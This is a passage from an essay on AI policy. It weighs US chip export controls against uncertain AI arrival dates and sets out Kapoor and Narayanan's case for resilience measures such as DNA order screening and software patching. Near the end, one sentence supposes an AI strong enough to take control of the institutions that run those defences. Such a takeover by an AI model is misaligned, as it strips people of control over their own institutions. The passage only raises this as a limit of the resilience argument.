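American controls on advanced chip sales to China depend more directly on when AI arrives. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei argued that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If the controls kept China from getting that many chips by then, he wrote, the United States and its allies might be the only countries with such AI. A month later, he said comparable AI would almost certainly arrive by 2030.

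On those dates, the controls have to work for only a few years. But they also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, and Ord warned in his essay for Forethought that by 2035 China would have had 13 years to get good at making chips. By then, the controls might have helped China take the lead. According to Ord, the White House considered this danger when drafting the controls, but officials were focused on AI arriving earlier.

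Suppose the controls help the United States if transformative AI arrives by early 2031 and harm it if AI arrives later. Ord gives the earlier arrival about a one-in-five chance, so the benefit would have to be more than four times as large as the harm to make the controls worthwhile. Under Kokotajlo's distribution, very powerful AI is more likely than not by then, so the controls could be worthwhile even if the benefit were slightly smaller than the harm. The 2031 cutoff is invented, but with any such cutoff, the value of the controls depends heavily on timelines.

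Amodei now also argues that the controls let democracies negotiate AI safety agreements from a position of strength. This argument also depends on timing, because China has less reason to make concessions once its own chips are good enough. A government that accepts the argument should seek an agreement while the advantage lasts.

### Measures that help on any date

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call chip controls a modest measure on which reasonable people can disagree. They think the controls do much less to keep dangerous capabilities from criminals, because open-weight models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones. To delay criminals by more than those few months, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to strong closed ones. Kapoor and Narayanan worry that the government's powers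 would then keep growing as AI improved.

They want governments to invest instead in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. When the internet let malicious programs spread around the world, people responded with better browsers and operating systems, automated testing, faster repairs and rewards for reporting flaws. Some programs can find software flaws far faster than any person. These have been freely available for years, and defenders made them a standard tool.

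The same approach can work against biological weapons. An attacker who gets good advice from an AI still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Companies that make DNA to order can check who is buying it and what it could be used for, and governments can track dangerous materials. These checks are useful whether attackers start using AI next year, in 2045 or never, so money spent on them isn't wasted if a forecast is wrong by twenty years.

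Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such work is politically difficult. A president can restrict a few AI companies by order, but protecting thousands of hospitals, schools and power companies takes legislation, money and cooperation between agencies. They also accept that attackers can use a new capability without waiting for the slow adoption that delays its economic effects. Their argument is mainly about misuse by people, and better software repairs and DNA checks would offer much less protection against an AI strong enough to take control of the institutions that run them.

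Resilience and delay can also support each other. Suppose a programme is securing 10,000 hospitals at a rate of 200 a month, and an attack will come in 20 months. The programme will have protected 4,000 hospitals by then. Delaying the attack by three months would raise this to 4,600, while doubling the programme's budget might raise it to 8,000. Without the programme, the delay would protect no hospitals.
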